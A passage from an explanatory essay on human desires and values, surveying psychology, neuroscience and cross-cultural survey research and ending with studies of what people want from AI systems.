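| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

The students who felt little in common with Elaine behaved as the egoist expected, but most of those who felt similar to her offered to help even when they could have left.

These results count against one egoistic explanation, but critics soon proposed others. One was that people who feel empathy help because they would otherwise feel guilty. Batson and colleagues tested this in *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1988) by giving some participants a good excuse not to help, such as learning that most people asked before them had declined. People who help mainly to avoid guilt should help less when they have such an excuse. Participants who felt little empathy did help less, but those who felt more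 empathy still tended to help.

In one of the five studies, participants who felt empathy were just as pleased when the other person's trouble ended without their help as when they had ended it themselves. This counts against another possible explanation, that people help because they look forward to feeling good about having helped. If that were their motive, they should be disappointed when somebody else solves the problem first.

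Robert Cialdini and colleagues offered a stronger alternative in *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987), arguing that empathy makes people sad and that they help to lift their mood. They gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that they would not expect helping to cheer them up. Participants who felt empathy helped less when they were told this, as the explanation predicted. Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which some participants expected something else to improve their mood soon. Those with high empathy helped about as often as high-empathy participants who had no such expectation, although they did not need to help to feel better.

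The dispute continued in the 1990s, when Cialdini proposed that people who empathise with someone come to see part of themselves in that person, so helping that person is a way of helping themselves. Batson's group then asked students to help someone from their own university or from a rival one. Empathy increased helping in both cases, though students presumably identified less with someone from the rival university.

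The philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder pointed out that the original design did not rule out one egoistic motive. A student who leaves the room no longer sees Elaine, but she may expect to keep thinking about her, and may help to spare herself those memories. In *Altruism or Psychological Escape* (2009), Stocks, Lishner and Decker tried to rule out this motive by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget what they had heard about the person in need. Those who felt empathy still helped.

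Each experiment tests one or two egoistic explanations, and a defender of egoism can always combine those that remain or propose another. As with hedonism, however, the theory becomes less informative each time its defender adds a hidden reward after seeing the results. On balance, the evidence favours Batson's view that people sometimes want another person's welfare for its own sake. The experiments do not show how common such desires are, because the samples were small and consisted mostly of American students.

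These experiments also do not show that people ultimately want everyone to do well. Batson's group later asked participants whether to move a seriously ill child up a waiting list, ahead of children who had been waiting longer or needed treatment more. The researchers had encouraged some participants to imagine the child's feelings. Most of them moved her up, but only about a third of the others did. Empathy made them want one child to do well, and they acted on that desire at the expense of the other children.

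### "Wanting" without "liking"

In the 1980s, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson began to study the brain to help learn whether people enjoy what they pursue. Many scientists then believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge could measure something close to enjoyment in rats by filming their faces. A rat licks its lips and sticks out its tongue when it tastes sugar, much as a human baby does, and gapes when it tastes something bitter.

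Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But when sugar water was put into the rats' mouths, they licked their lips as often as before. They still seemed to enjoy food but would no longer do anything to get it.

By contrast, mice genetically altered to have more dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no more enjoyment when they tasted it. In other experiments, Berridge's group injected opioids into a small part of a brain region called the nucleus accumbens, and the animals showed more signs of enjoyment. Different mechanisms therefore seem to drive pursuit and enjoyment, though they usually work together.

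Berridge and Robinson call the first "wanting" and the second "liking". They use quotation marks because "wanting" here means a pull towards a reward or a sign of it, and need not involve any thought about what the reward will be like. "Liking" similarly means the brain's immediate reaction to a pleasant thing, whether or not the animal notices that reaction.

A hedonist could accept all of this and say that people are moved by the pleasure they *expect*, whether or not they get it. Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, tested something close to this in 2013. They taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated it and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted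 the salt water in their new state, so all their experience of the lever had taught them to expect something disgusting.

An experiment published in 2020 by Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge is harder for a hedonist to explain. A hedonist might say that the rats in the salt experiment somehow worked out that salt would now taste good, but the rats in this one had no evident pleasure to look forward to. The researchers used a laser to stimulate part of a rat's amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever the rat was close to a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Some rats kept returning to touch the rod, although it hurt them each time.

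Researchers cannot do such things to people, so the human evidence is less direct. In a 1991 study by Richard Lamb and colleagues, men who had used heroin worked at a lever to get injections. They worked for a very low dose of morphine, though they reported that it felt no different from a placebo. In another small study, Marco Leyton and colleagues had cocaine users drink a mixture that temporarily lowers dopamine. The users craved the drug less but got as high from it as before.

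Some medicines for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine and can have the reverse effect. A minority of patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. In a survey of more than 3,000 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), 17 per cent of those taking such drugs had such a problem, compared with 7 per cent of the others. This shows that the drugs can strengthen urges, but it does not show that the patients' enjoyment stays the same.

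The separation may also be less complete in people than in rats. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that volunteers reported more pleasure from music after taking a drug that raises dopamine, and less after taking one that blocks it. The pleasure of music may depend on anticipation in a way that the pleasure of tasting sugar does not.

These findings count against any theory that defines desire as the expectation of pleasure, because they show that an animal can be drawn to an object without expecting to enjoy it. They are less informative about a person's considered wishes. Berridge distinguishes "wanting" in his sense from ordinary desires for a goal, such as a smoker's desire to give up. The smoker may feel a strong urge for a cigarette that she expects not to enjoy and would rather not smoke. A device that inferred her desires from what she reached for would record the urge, but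 could miss both how much she enjoys smoking and her wish to give up.

### An exchange rate between juices

Even if desires have no common object, the brain might compare them on a common scale. The neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such a scale in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006). They recorded the activity of more than 900 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, while two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

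The researchers used each monkey's choices to work out how much it valued one juice relative to another. Suppose a monkey always takes one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, but always takes ten drops of apple over one of grape. At some amount of apple between two and ten drops, it should be equally likely to take either. The researchers can find that amount by offering many combinations and fitting a curve to the share of trials on which the monkey takes apple. If the curve passes 50 per cent at four drops of apple, one drop of grape is worth four of apple to that monkey, and three drops of grape are worth twelve of apple.

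Padoa-Schioppa and Assad next checked whether any neurons followed this exchange rate. The monkey values four drops of apple and one drop of grape equally, so a neuron that tracked value should fire equally for both, and more for two drops of grape. A neuron that tracked the amount of juice should fire more for the four drops of apple than for the one drop of grape. They found neurons that tracked value when the monkey made its choice. Other neurons tracked the value of just one of the juices, and a third group responded to which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount. None of these patterns depended on whether the juice was on the left or the right, so the neurons were not just preparing a movement.

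When Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later added a third juice, the monkeys' exchange rates were consistent. If a drop of A was worth two drops of B, and a drop of B was worth three of C, a drop of A was worth about six of C. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues showed that weak electrical stimulation of the same region could change which juice monkeys chose. Activity in these neurons can therefore influence the choice, rather than only reflecting a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

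Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that these neurons adjust their scale to the range of values on offer. A neuron may fire at its maximum for an option worth three units if that is the best available, but only for one worth ten if the best is worth ten. The same firing rate can therefore stand for different values, depending on the range.

In people, scientists have mostly used brain scanners that measure changes in blood flow. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined 13 such studies in *The Root of All Value* (2012), in which participants had valued different kinds of reward, including food and money. Across the studies, activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with how much people valued the reward, whatever it was. Levy and Glimcher concluded that the brain converts different rewards into a "common currency" there before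 comparing them.

A scanner cannot show individual neurons. The smallest area it can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands or more, so different neurons in the same spot might track the value of food and the value of money. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty addressed this problem in 2013 by training a computer program to recognise the pattern of activity that went with high value for one kind of good. In part of the region, the program could also recognise high value for other kinds. Elsewhere, the patterns were specific to one kind. The human brain may therefore use both a general scale of value and separate scales for particular kinds of good.

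### Choosing without a scale

In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain doesn't normally work out a value for each option on a common scale and then pick the highest. Economists infer values from choices and claim only that people choose *as if* they were comparing such numbers. Neural activity that correlates with these values may reflect something else that varies with them. For example, a monkey that expects a valuable drink is also more alert and pays more attention, and either could make a neuron fire faster.

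Hayden and Niv also point out that people and animals can choose well without calculating values. A shopper may buy the brand she bought last time, or compare two phones on battery life alone. An animal can learn directly which action to take. Each time an action turns out well, the animal becomes a little more likely to repeat it in the same situation, without needing to store how good the result was.

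Experiments on human learning give this idea some support. In a 2018 study by Sophie Bavard and colleagues, participants learned to choose between symbols that paid money with different probabilities. In one pair, the better symbol paid 10 cents three-quarters of the time, an average of 7.5 cents. In another pair, the worse symbol paid 1 euro a quarter of the time, an average of 25 cents. Yet when the researchers later offered these two symbols together, participants tended to choose the 10-cent one. They seem to have learned which symbol was better within its pair more than what each was worth.

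This result could also arise if the brain adjusts its scale of values to each pair, as the neurons Padoa-Schioppa recorded do, so it does not prove that the brain has no values. Defenders of the common currency can also ask how a monkey that has only learned actions copes with amounts and combinations it has rarely seen. Hayden and Niv allow that people can work out a value when they need to, such as when deciding how much to bid at an auction. They disagree with Levy and Glimcher about whether the brain does this by default.

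Even if Levy and Glimcher are right, it doesn't follow that people ultimately want one thing, because people can value different things on a common scale. If a monkey's neuron fires equally for one drop of grape juice and four drops of apple juice, that shows only that this monkey would trade one for the other.

The method cannot easily detect when someone is unable to compare two options, because the monkey has to take one of the juices. Suppose it had no preference when offered between three and six drops of apple juice, and picked arbitrarily. The researchers would see a flatter curve, but it would still pass 50 per cent somewhere, and they would report an exchange rate. Raz's chooser could produce the same kind of curve if she had to pick between law and music repeatedly, with a slightly different salary each time.

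Someone choosing between two careers, though, will probably make that choice only once. A monkey knows both juices well, makes hundreds of choices in a session and tastes the result within seconds. She has tried neither career, may wait years for the results and may change as a person in the meantime. Brain areas that track the value of snacks and small sums of money might also play a part in her decision, but an experiment with snacks cannot show that they do, or that she has any exchange rate between the two careers.

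## Surveys of what people value across cultures

Researchers can survey thousands of people about which of two careers they would choose, but the answers record what people think they would do rather than what they actually do.

### Choices that people expect to make them less happy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. They gave each group some of 13 hypothetical choices. One was between an $80,000-a-year job that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a $140,000-a-year job with unusual hours that allowed about 6. Most respondents said both which option would give them "a happier life as a whole" and which they thought they would choose.

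These questions compare people's choices with the happiness they expect, not the happiness they later get. Someone who takes a better-paid job and is miserable may have misjudged how he would feel. Misjudgment can't explain his choice if he says beforehand that another job would make him happier but that he would still take the better-paid one. If he is right about what he would do, he is not choosing what he believes will make him happiest.

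On average, the two answers matched 83 per cent of the time, but the rate varied greatly between choices. The table shows the mismatches among Cornell students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 3% | 2% |
| Concert or a friend's birthday dinner | 15% | 7% |
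| Livelier university or more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting internship or boring one that helps a career | 35% | 3% |

Of the students in the last row, 62 per cent thought the interesting internship would make them happier, but more than half of those students would have taken the boring one.

The mismatches mostly went in one direction. If careless answers had caused them, there should have been about as many in each direction, as there were for the apple and the orange. In all seven choices that involved money, more people would have taken the money than expected it to make them happier. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any mismatch in their own answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret one.

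Weakness of will might explain some cases, since people can expect to give in to a temptation they would rather resist. The researchers therefore also asked many respondents what they would *want* themselves to choose. Their answers differed from what they expected to choose in 28 per cent of cases, but excluding those cases did not change the main conclusions.

The researchers also had the students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family were the strongest predictors of choices after the researchers accounted for the student's own expected happiness. That happiness was still by far the best single predictor. It alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices, compared with 21 per cent for the other 11 aspects together and 41 per cent for all 12. For the two internships, however,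 happiness alone accounted for only 24 per cent, and the other aspects added another 13 percentage points.

As Butler's argument suggests, expected happiness would predict people's choices even if they wanted purpose or status for its own sake, so the 83 per cent is not strong evidence for psychological hedonism. The mismatches are more informative, because a psychological hedonist has to explain each of them.

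The number of mismatches also depends on which options researchers offer. Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the Denver patients to imagine being a painter who could work in a style that would bring $40,000 a year and fame after death, or in a more popular style that would bring more money but no lasting impact. Each patient saw three versions with different incomes. Among those whose answers changed sensibly as the income rose, 22 per cent gave mismatched answers for at least one income, compared with an average of 12 per cent for each income. Someone who never gives up happiness in a survey might therefore do so if offered different options.

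A hedonist can reply that "a happier life" does not mean the same as "more pleasure". The researchers tried several wordings, but none removed the mismatches. In Denver, the question about being "more satisfied with life" came closest to people's choices, with 11 per cent mismatches, compared with 17 per cent for each of two questions about happiness. A more serious limitation is that the choices were hypothetical. A student may say that she would take the useful internship because it sounds sensible, and then take the interesting one.

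### Trading points of one good for another

Surveys can also measure how much of one good people would give up for another. The same group of economists tried this in 2014 with about 4,600 Americans and 136 aspects of life, ranging from physical health to being remembered after death. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary futures in which some aspects were slightly, somewhat or much better. Family, health, security, personal values and freedom of choice weighed heavily in their choices, as did some measures of happiness and life satisfaction. Power over other people and social status had almost no weight.

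In the working paper *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used numbers instead of words. Respondents first rated their level of each aspect over the past year from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from those levels. For example, a woman might choose between 2 more points for her family's happiness and 6 more for having her culture and traditions honoured. If she finds these equally attractive, she values a point of family happiness three times as much as a point of the other aspect. The researchers assume that, apart from random errors, respondents pick the option with the greater total value, which is the number of points multiplied by the value of each point.

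The main estimates come from 574,282 such choices by 896 Americans, covering 126 aspects. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. Other aspects of family life, financial security and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and respondents agreed more on its value than on the value of many specific goods. Status, feeling generous and doing one's duty came near the bottom.

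The researchers inferred the 67-point figure from a statistical model and from chains of comparisons, because the largest change they offered respondents was 8 points. In these chains, respondents preferred children's health to a second aspect, and the second to a third. The order of the aspects is more certain than the exact ratios. It stayed nearly the same when the researchers measured changes in each aspect relative to how much people's ratings of it varied, rather than in points.

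The estimates describe what people want more of, given what they already have. A woman with many close friends may put little value on another point of friendship and still be devastated to lose them all. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compare how much each person values more of something with how much of it she already has. If people with poor health value an extra point of health more than healthy people do, they may lack something that everybody wants. But people probably have different tastes if those who already have a lot of excitement value extra excitement more than others do. It was common for people with less of something to value an extra point of it more, especially for many aspects of health and money. An assistant that inferred values only from how eagerly its users pursued each good could mistake a shortage for a difference in values.

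People may place a low value on life satisfaction and still care how their lives go, because the survey asked them to imagine one aspect changing while everything else stayed the same. A mother who chooses her child's health over her own life satisfaction has to imagine becoming more satisfied even though her child, her health and her finances are no better. That satisfaction may seem to her like just a pleasant mood. She could reasonably care more about the things that make life satisfying than about the satisfaction itself.

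People may also have given answers that made them look good. The researchers asked separately whether someone would play down a wish for each aspect because admitting it might look bad. The answers accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation between the aspects' estimated values. Correcting for this left most of the ranking unchanged, with children's health still first.

The method assumes that each person has a common scale, which is part of the reason it produces one. Respondents could tick a box labelled "This decision does not make sense" and select a reason, such as that the two aspects were too similar, did not apply to them or left them indifferent. Being unable to compare the aspects was not a listed reason. Someone in that position, like Raz's chooser, would have had to type her own explanation or pick arbitrarily, and her arbitrary picks would still have been used to calculate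 an exchange rate.

Americans of different ages, incomes and backgrounds gave fairly similar answers on average, and people within each group differed from one another much more than the groups did. In the 2014 survey, liberals and conservatives largely agreed about what they wanted for themselves, but not always about public life. When they voted on imaginary national policies, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first among 131 aspects, and conservatives ranked it 113th.

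### Ideal lives in different countries

Both surveys relied on the assumption that more of a good thing is better. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues tested that assumption in 2018 by asking people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose if they could have as much as they liked. They also asked how intelligent people would ideally be and how long they would ideally live. Their first study had 2,392 participants, and their second had 6,239 in 27 countries.

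Many participants did not ask for the maximum. The typical participant wanted to live to about 90, or to about 120 if guaranteed eternal youth, and wanted an IQ of about 130, which is high but far from exceptional. The researchers call some cultures, such as those of China and Japan, holistic because people there put more emphasis on context, change and contradiction. Participants from these cultures chose lower levels of every good than participants elsewhere.

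This difference may partly reflect how people use rating scales. In some earlier studies, East Asian students chose the middle of a scale more often than North American students did. Two features of Hornsey's study suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Participants gave their ideal lifespan in years, which makes this habit less likely to affect their answers. The cultures also did not differ when participants described an ideal society rather than an ideal life for themselves, and a habit of choosing moderate numbers should have affected both sets of answers.

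A person who wants a moderate amount of happiness may still want it for its own sake, just as someone can want a warm room without wanting it as hot as possible. But a system that always tried to make her happier would eventually work against her stated ideal.

In 2020, Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea and the United States whether they would choose a happy life, a meaningful life or a psychologically rich life if they could have only one. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. The happy life was the most popular choice, but many people chose the meaningful life, and between about 7 and 17 per cent in each country chose the psychologically rich life.

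The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 South Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the South Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Someone might regret never living abroad, for example, without believing it would have made her happier.

People who must choose one life reveal their priority, but not everything they want. A woman who picks the happy life may also want meaning, and would probably expect a meaningless life to make her unhappy. A hedonist would find it harder to explain why others chose meaning or richness, unless those people expected such a life to be more pleasant in the end.

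### Schwartz's circle of values

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz has produced the most widely used list of human values. In his original survey, people rate more than 50 items, such as "wealth", "an exciting life" and "honouring parents", as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A later version replaces the abstract words with short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person.

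Schwartz sorts the answers into ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. He found these groups by mapping the answers so that items lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. The ten values form a rough circle on the map, with power and achievement opposite universalism and benevolence, and self-direction and stimulation opposite security, conformity and tradition.

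Researchers have to adjust people's ratings before comparing their priorities. Suppose Amira rates benevolence 7, security 6 and power 5, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Amira rates power higher than Ben rates benevolence, but she may just use higher numbers. Subtracting each person's average, which is 6 for her and 3 for him, gives both scores of 1, 0 and −1, so their priorities are the same. The adjustment also removes any real difference in how much they care about values overall, so it cannot show whether benevolence matters more to Amira than to Ben.

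In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared these priorities using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, along with samples of teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked at the top, security, conformity, achievement and hedonism in the middle, and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the average ranking across all samples, where 1 is a perfect match.

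This is some of the best evidence for a shared list. It is also evidence that people do not *think* pleasure guides their lives, though a psychological hedonist would answer that people do not know their own motives. But the agreement is between national averages, and individuals within one country can have very different priorities. Two countries could have the same average ranking even if half the people in each put security first and the other half put adventure first.

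Concern for everyone ranks high in Schwartz's surveys, but people in the 2025 American survey gave up little for aspects such as social justice. These findings are compatible because Schwartz asks people which principles guide their lives, while the American respondents chose what they would improve if they could improve only one thing slightly. For example, a mother who sincerely believes in justice for everyone may still choose her daughter's health.

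The circle also makes it harder to turn the list into a specification. According to Schwartz, values sit opposite each other because acting on one tends to obstruct the other. A man who leaves the family farm to work abroad gains independence but gives up some tradition. If his brother stays, both men may still value independence and tradition, and disagree only about which should come first.

### Needs that people may not want

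Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, proposes a shorter list. It claims that everybody needs autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (having close connections with others). Deci and Ryan define a need as something people must have to develop and be well, so a person could need autonomy without wanting it.

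Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested this claim in 2015 with 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Participants rated how far their lives satisfied or frustrated each need and how strongly they wanted it satisfied. In all four countries, satisfaction of each need was associated with greater well-being, even after the researchers accounted for the other two. The association was about as strong for people who said they cared little about a need as for those who said they cared a lot.

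If this is right, the three needs may belong on a list of what is good for people rather than a list of what they want. A young man who says he does not care about making his own decisions might still do better if he made them. But the study measured everything at one time, so it cannot show that autonomy made people feel better. People in good spirits may also feel freer and more capable. The participants were mostly students from four countries, which is a narrow sample for a claim about all human beings.

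In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed a much larger sample, using answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries to the Gallup World Poll. The questions were short and concrete, such as whether people had lacked money for food in the past year, whether they had relatives or friends they could count on, and whether others had treated them with respect the day before. Tay and Diener grouped the answers into six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. They then compared how well these needs were met with how people rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10 and how they had felt the day before.

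People around the world tended to report greater well-being when their needs were met, but different needs were associated with different kinds of well-being. Food and shelter were most strongly associated with how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most strongly associated with pleasant feelings. Each need made a largely separate contribution, so having friends did not make up for lacking food. People also rated their lives higher when others in their country had their needs met, even if their own needs were no better met.

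These results suggest that the needs do not all produce a single quantity called "well-being". *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that when people rate their own well-being, studies typically find at least three distinguishable components with a common statistical core. For example, income predicts how satisfied people are with their lives but not how happy they feel. A government could therefore raise its citizens' life satisfaction by making them richer, without making them feel any happier.

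### Goods that rise together

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the sociologist Byron Johnson direct the Global Flourishing Study, which follows the same people over several years. Its first results, published in 2025, cover more than 200,000 people in 22 countries on all six inhabited continents. Participants answer 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two for each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. For example, they rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole, how worthwhile the things they do seem, and how often they worry about paying for ordinary monthly expenses.

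The average score ranged from about 6 in Japan to about 8 in Indonesia. Within a country, people who score high in one area tend to score high in the others, but this pattern is weaker between countries. Several rich countries did well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships, while some middle-income countries, including Indonesia, showed the reverse. A single average doesn't show these differences, because a rich country with weaker relationships can have the same score as a poorer country with stronger ones.

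Goods that rise and fall together are still different goods, just as height and weight are different even though taller people tend to be heavier. Health and friendship may go together because friends look after each other when they are ill, because healthy people find it easier to go out, or because money helps with both. None of these explanations implies that a person wants health and friendship for the sake of something the two have in common. If a treatment would cure a woman but force her to move far from her friends, she can't use the correlation to decide whether to accept it.

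The way people use scales can also make goods appear more closely related than they are. Suppose health and friendship are unrelated in a group, but half its members add 2 points to every answer because they like high numbers. Those members will report both better health and better friendships, so the two ratings will be correlated. Following the same people over time helps, because a habit that never changes can't explain why a person's ratings rise.

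A similar problem affects comparisons between people. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* points out that a step from 6 to 7 may not mean the same improvement for everyone, although researchers routinely average such scores as if it did. If Japanese participants avoid high numbers, some of the gap between Japan and Indonesia comes from how people use the scale. Schwartz's adjustment would not solve this, because subtracting each person's average would also remove any real difference in how well people's lives are going overall.

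Translation can also change a question's meaning. The German word *Glück* means both "happiness" and "luck", so a German and an English speaker may answer slightly different questions. Researchers often have a second translator put the questions back into the original language, which catches errors but can miss differences in connotation. Even people who share a language may understand a question differently, and so may the researchers who use their answers. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) found that economists make inconsistent assumptions about whether answers to happiness questions cover only the respondent or also her family, and about how much of her life they refer to, sometimes when using the same data.

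Researchers can partly correct for differences in how groups use a rating scale by asking everyone to rate the life of the same imaginary person. If participants in Jakarta give an 8 to a woman with a steady job, a bad back and two close friends, and participants in Tokyo give her a 6, researchers can use the gap to adjust the ratings both groups give their own lives. This works only if both groups imagine the same woman, and they may disagree about what counts as a "close friend".

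## What people ask of AI systems and what their use of them shows

People who disagree about what counts as a "close friend" may also disagree about what counts as a "truthful" AI system. This matters to developers because truthfulness is the quality people mention most often when describing how an AI system should behave.

### Instructions for an AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed part of PRISM, a dataset that combines a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries with records of participants' conversations with language models. The survey asked people to imagine they were instructing an AI language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, what traits it should always have, what it should avoid, and how it should adapt to different situations, such as professional work and storytelling. The average answer was 40 words.

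To sort the answers, the researchers started with a list of values that builds on Schwartz's and adapted it for AI. For example, they added a category for human-likeness and used "social order" to cover guardrails, the restrictions that make a system refuse some requests. One researcher then read every answer and recorded whether the person wanted a value, opposed it or had mixed feelings about it. The table gives the number of people in each group for some of the values.

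| | Wanted it | Mixed | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Protection from harm | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Human-likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

About 49 per cent of respondents asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25 per cent. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, but this does not follow from low percentages alone. Nobody asked for an untruthful or useless AI, so people who did not mention truthfulness or usefulness may have taken them for granted.

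Responses about human-likeness are better evidence of disagreement. Of the 229 people who raised the subject, 131 (57 per cent) asked for it and 76 (33 per cent) rejected it. Some wanted a warm, funny AI that showed empathy, and one thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way". Others wanted it to keep its distance or worried that it might replace human relationships. People also disagreed about guardrails, which some saw as protection and others as censorship.

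About 18 per cent did not want an AI to influence its users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and many objected to bias but disagreed about its direction. One respondent complained of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and another of a "white male eurocentric" one. Changing the AI's answers to satisfy one of these people would probably make it seem more biased to the other.

### Several standards of truth

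Most people who wanted truthfulness simply asked for facts or accuracy. Those who explained what they meant had different standards. Some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned processes such as peer review and fact-checking. Some people wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and thought that "political correctness" got in the way.

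Suppose that people with different standards ask an AI whether a vaccine is safe, and it reports the expert consensus. The answer will satisfy someone who trusts experts. Someone who wants every worldview to have equal weight will also expect the case against the vaccine, and someone who suspects experts of hiding unpopular facts may not believe the answer. Similarly, one PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the model's correct replies as propaganda.

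Respondents also often wanted an AI to admit when it was unsure. People could agree on this request even if they disagreed about what makes a claim true.

People who want accurate answers can't always recognise them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors. Developers have since replaced the models in PRISM, so this error rate is out of date, but the problem remains for any training method that relies on people's choices between answers. A user who asks for accuracy and then picks a well-written but incorrect answer still wants accuracy and just hasn't noticed the mistake.

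Choices between answers also leave out the conditions that people attach to their wishes. One respondent wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". If this person preferred a formal answer one day and asked for a chatty one the next, a developer who saw only which answers the person chose might think the preferences were inconsistent.

All the survey's respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and few came from Africa, South America or Asia. The question was one of about 20, and the survey typically took 13 minutes, so the answers show only what came to mind first.

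The coding is also uncertain. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and her agreement with the first, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 0 when two coders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would make them agree on 80 per cent of answers and they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is 0.5, because 90 is halfway between 80 and 100. The two coders interpreted friendliness and customisation differently, so the figures for those values are especially rough.

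Nobody asked for meaning in life, inner harmony or a sense of belonging. This does not show that people don't want these things, because the question was about how an AI should behave. Someone choosing an accountant will ask for accuracy and discretion, and is unlikely to mention love. Respondents may also have wanted most of the qualities they requested, including truthfulness, only as a means to something else.

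### What people would do with the help

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible. An interviewer has to ask the second question to find out what people hope to gain from AI.

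Claude also used the answers to place each person in one category. The largest group, 18.8 per cent, wanted to do better work. The next largest groups wanted personal growth or well-being (13.7 per cent), help with organising life (13.5 per cent), more free time (11.1 per cent) and financial independence (9.7 per cent). Smaller groups wanted to solve problems such as disease and poverty, build a business, learn, or make art. Someone who wanted both free time and money counted towards only one category, so these figures exaggerate how much people differ.

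Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would bring, they talked about their families. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic concluded that people in several of the largest categories wanted AI to help them live "better, more enjoyable lives".

This phrase, like "happiness" in Aristotle's remark, may mean different things to different people. The interviewer's question also encourages people to name a further end, because when asked what better work would make possible, it is awkward to reply that you just like doing it well. Even so, about a quarter of the visions concerned doing better and more fulfilling work rather than escaping it.

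The interviews suggest that people agree more about means than about ends. Many people want AI to give them free time and money, which are useful for almost anything else they might want. The Colombian worker spent the free time cooking, while a freelancer in Japan wanted it for reading books. An assistant that aimed only to save its users as much time as possible might order the Colombian family's dinner from a restaurant, even though the worker wanted the time in order to cook.

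The participants were Claude users who had accepted an invitation to talk about AI, so they do not represent people in general. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found broad agreement on most questions about AI across political, regional and educational groups. Respondents were eager for its benefits, feared disruption and wanted AI companies to be accountable. This agreement is consistent with the variety in the interviews, because two people can both want accountable companies and still have different plans for their free time.

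### Clicks and stated wishes

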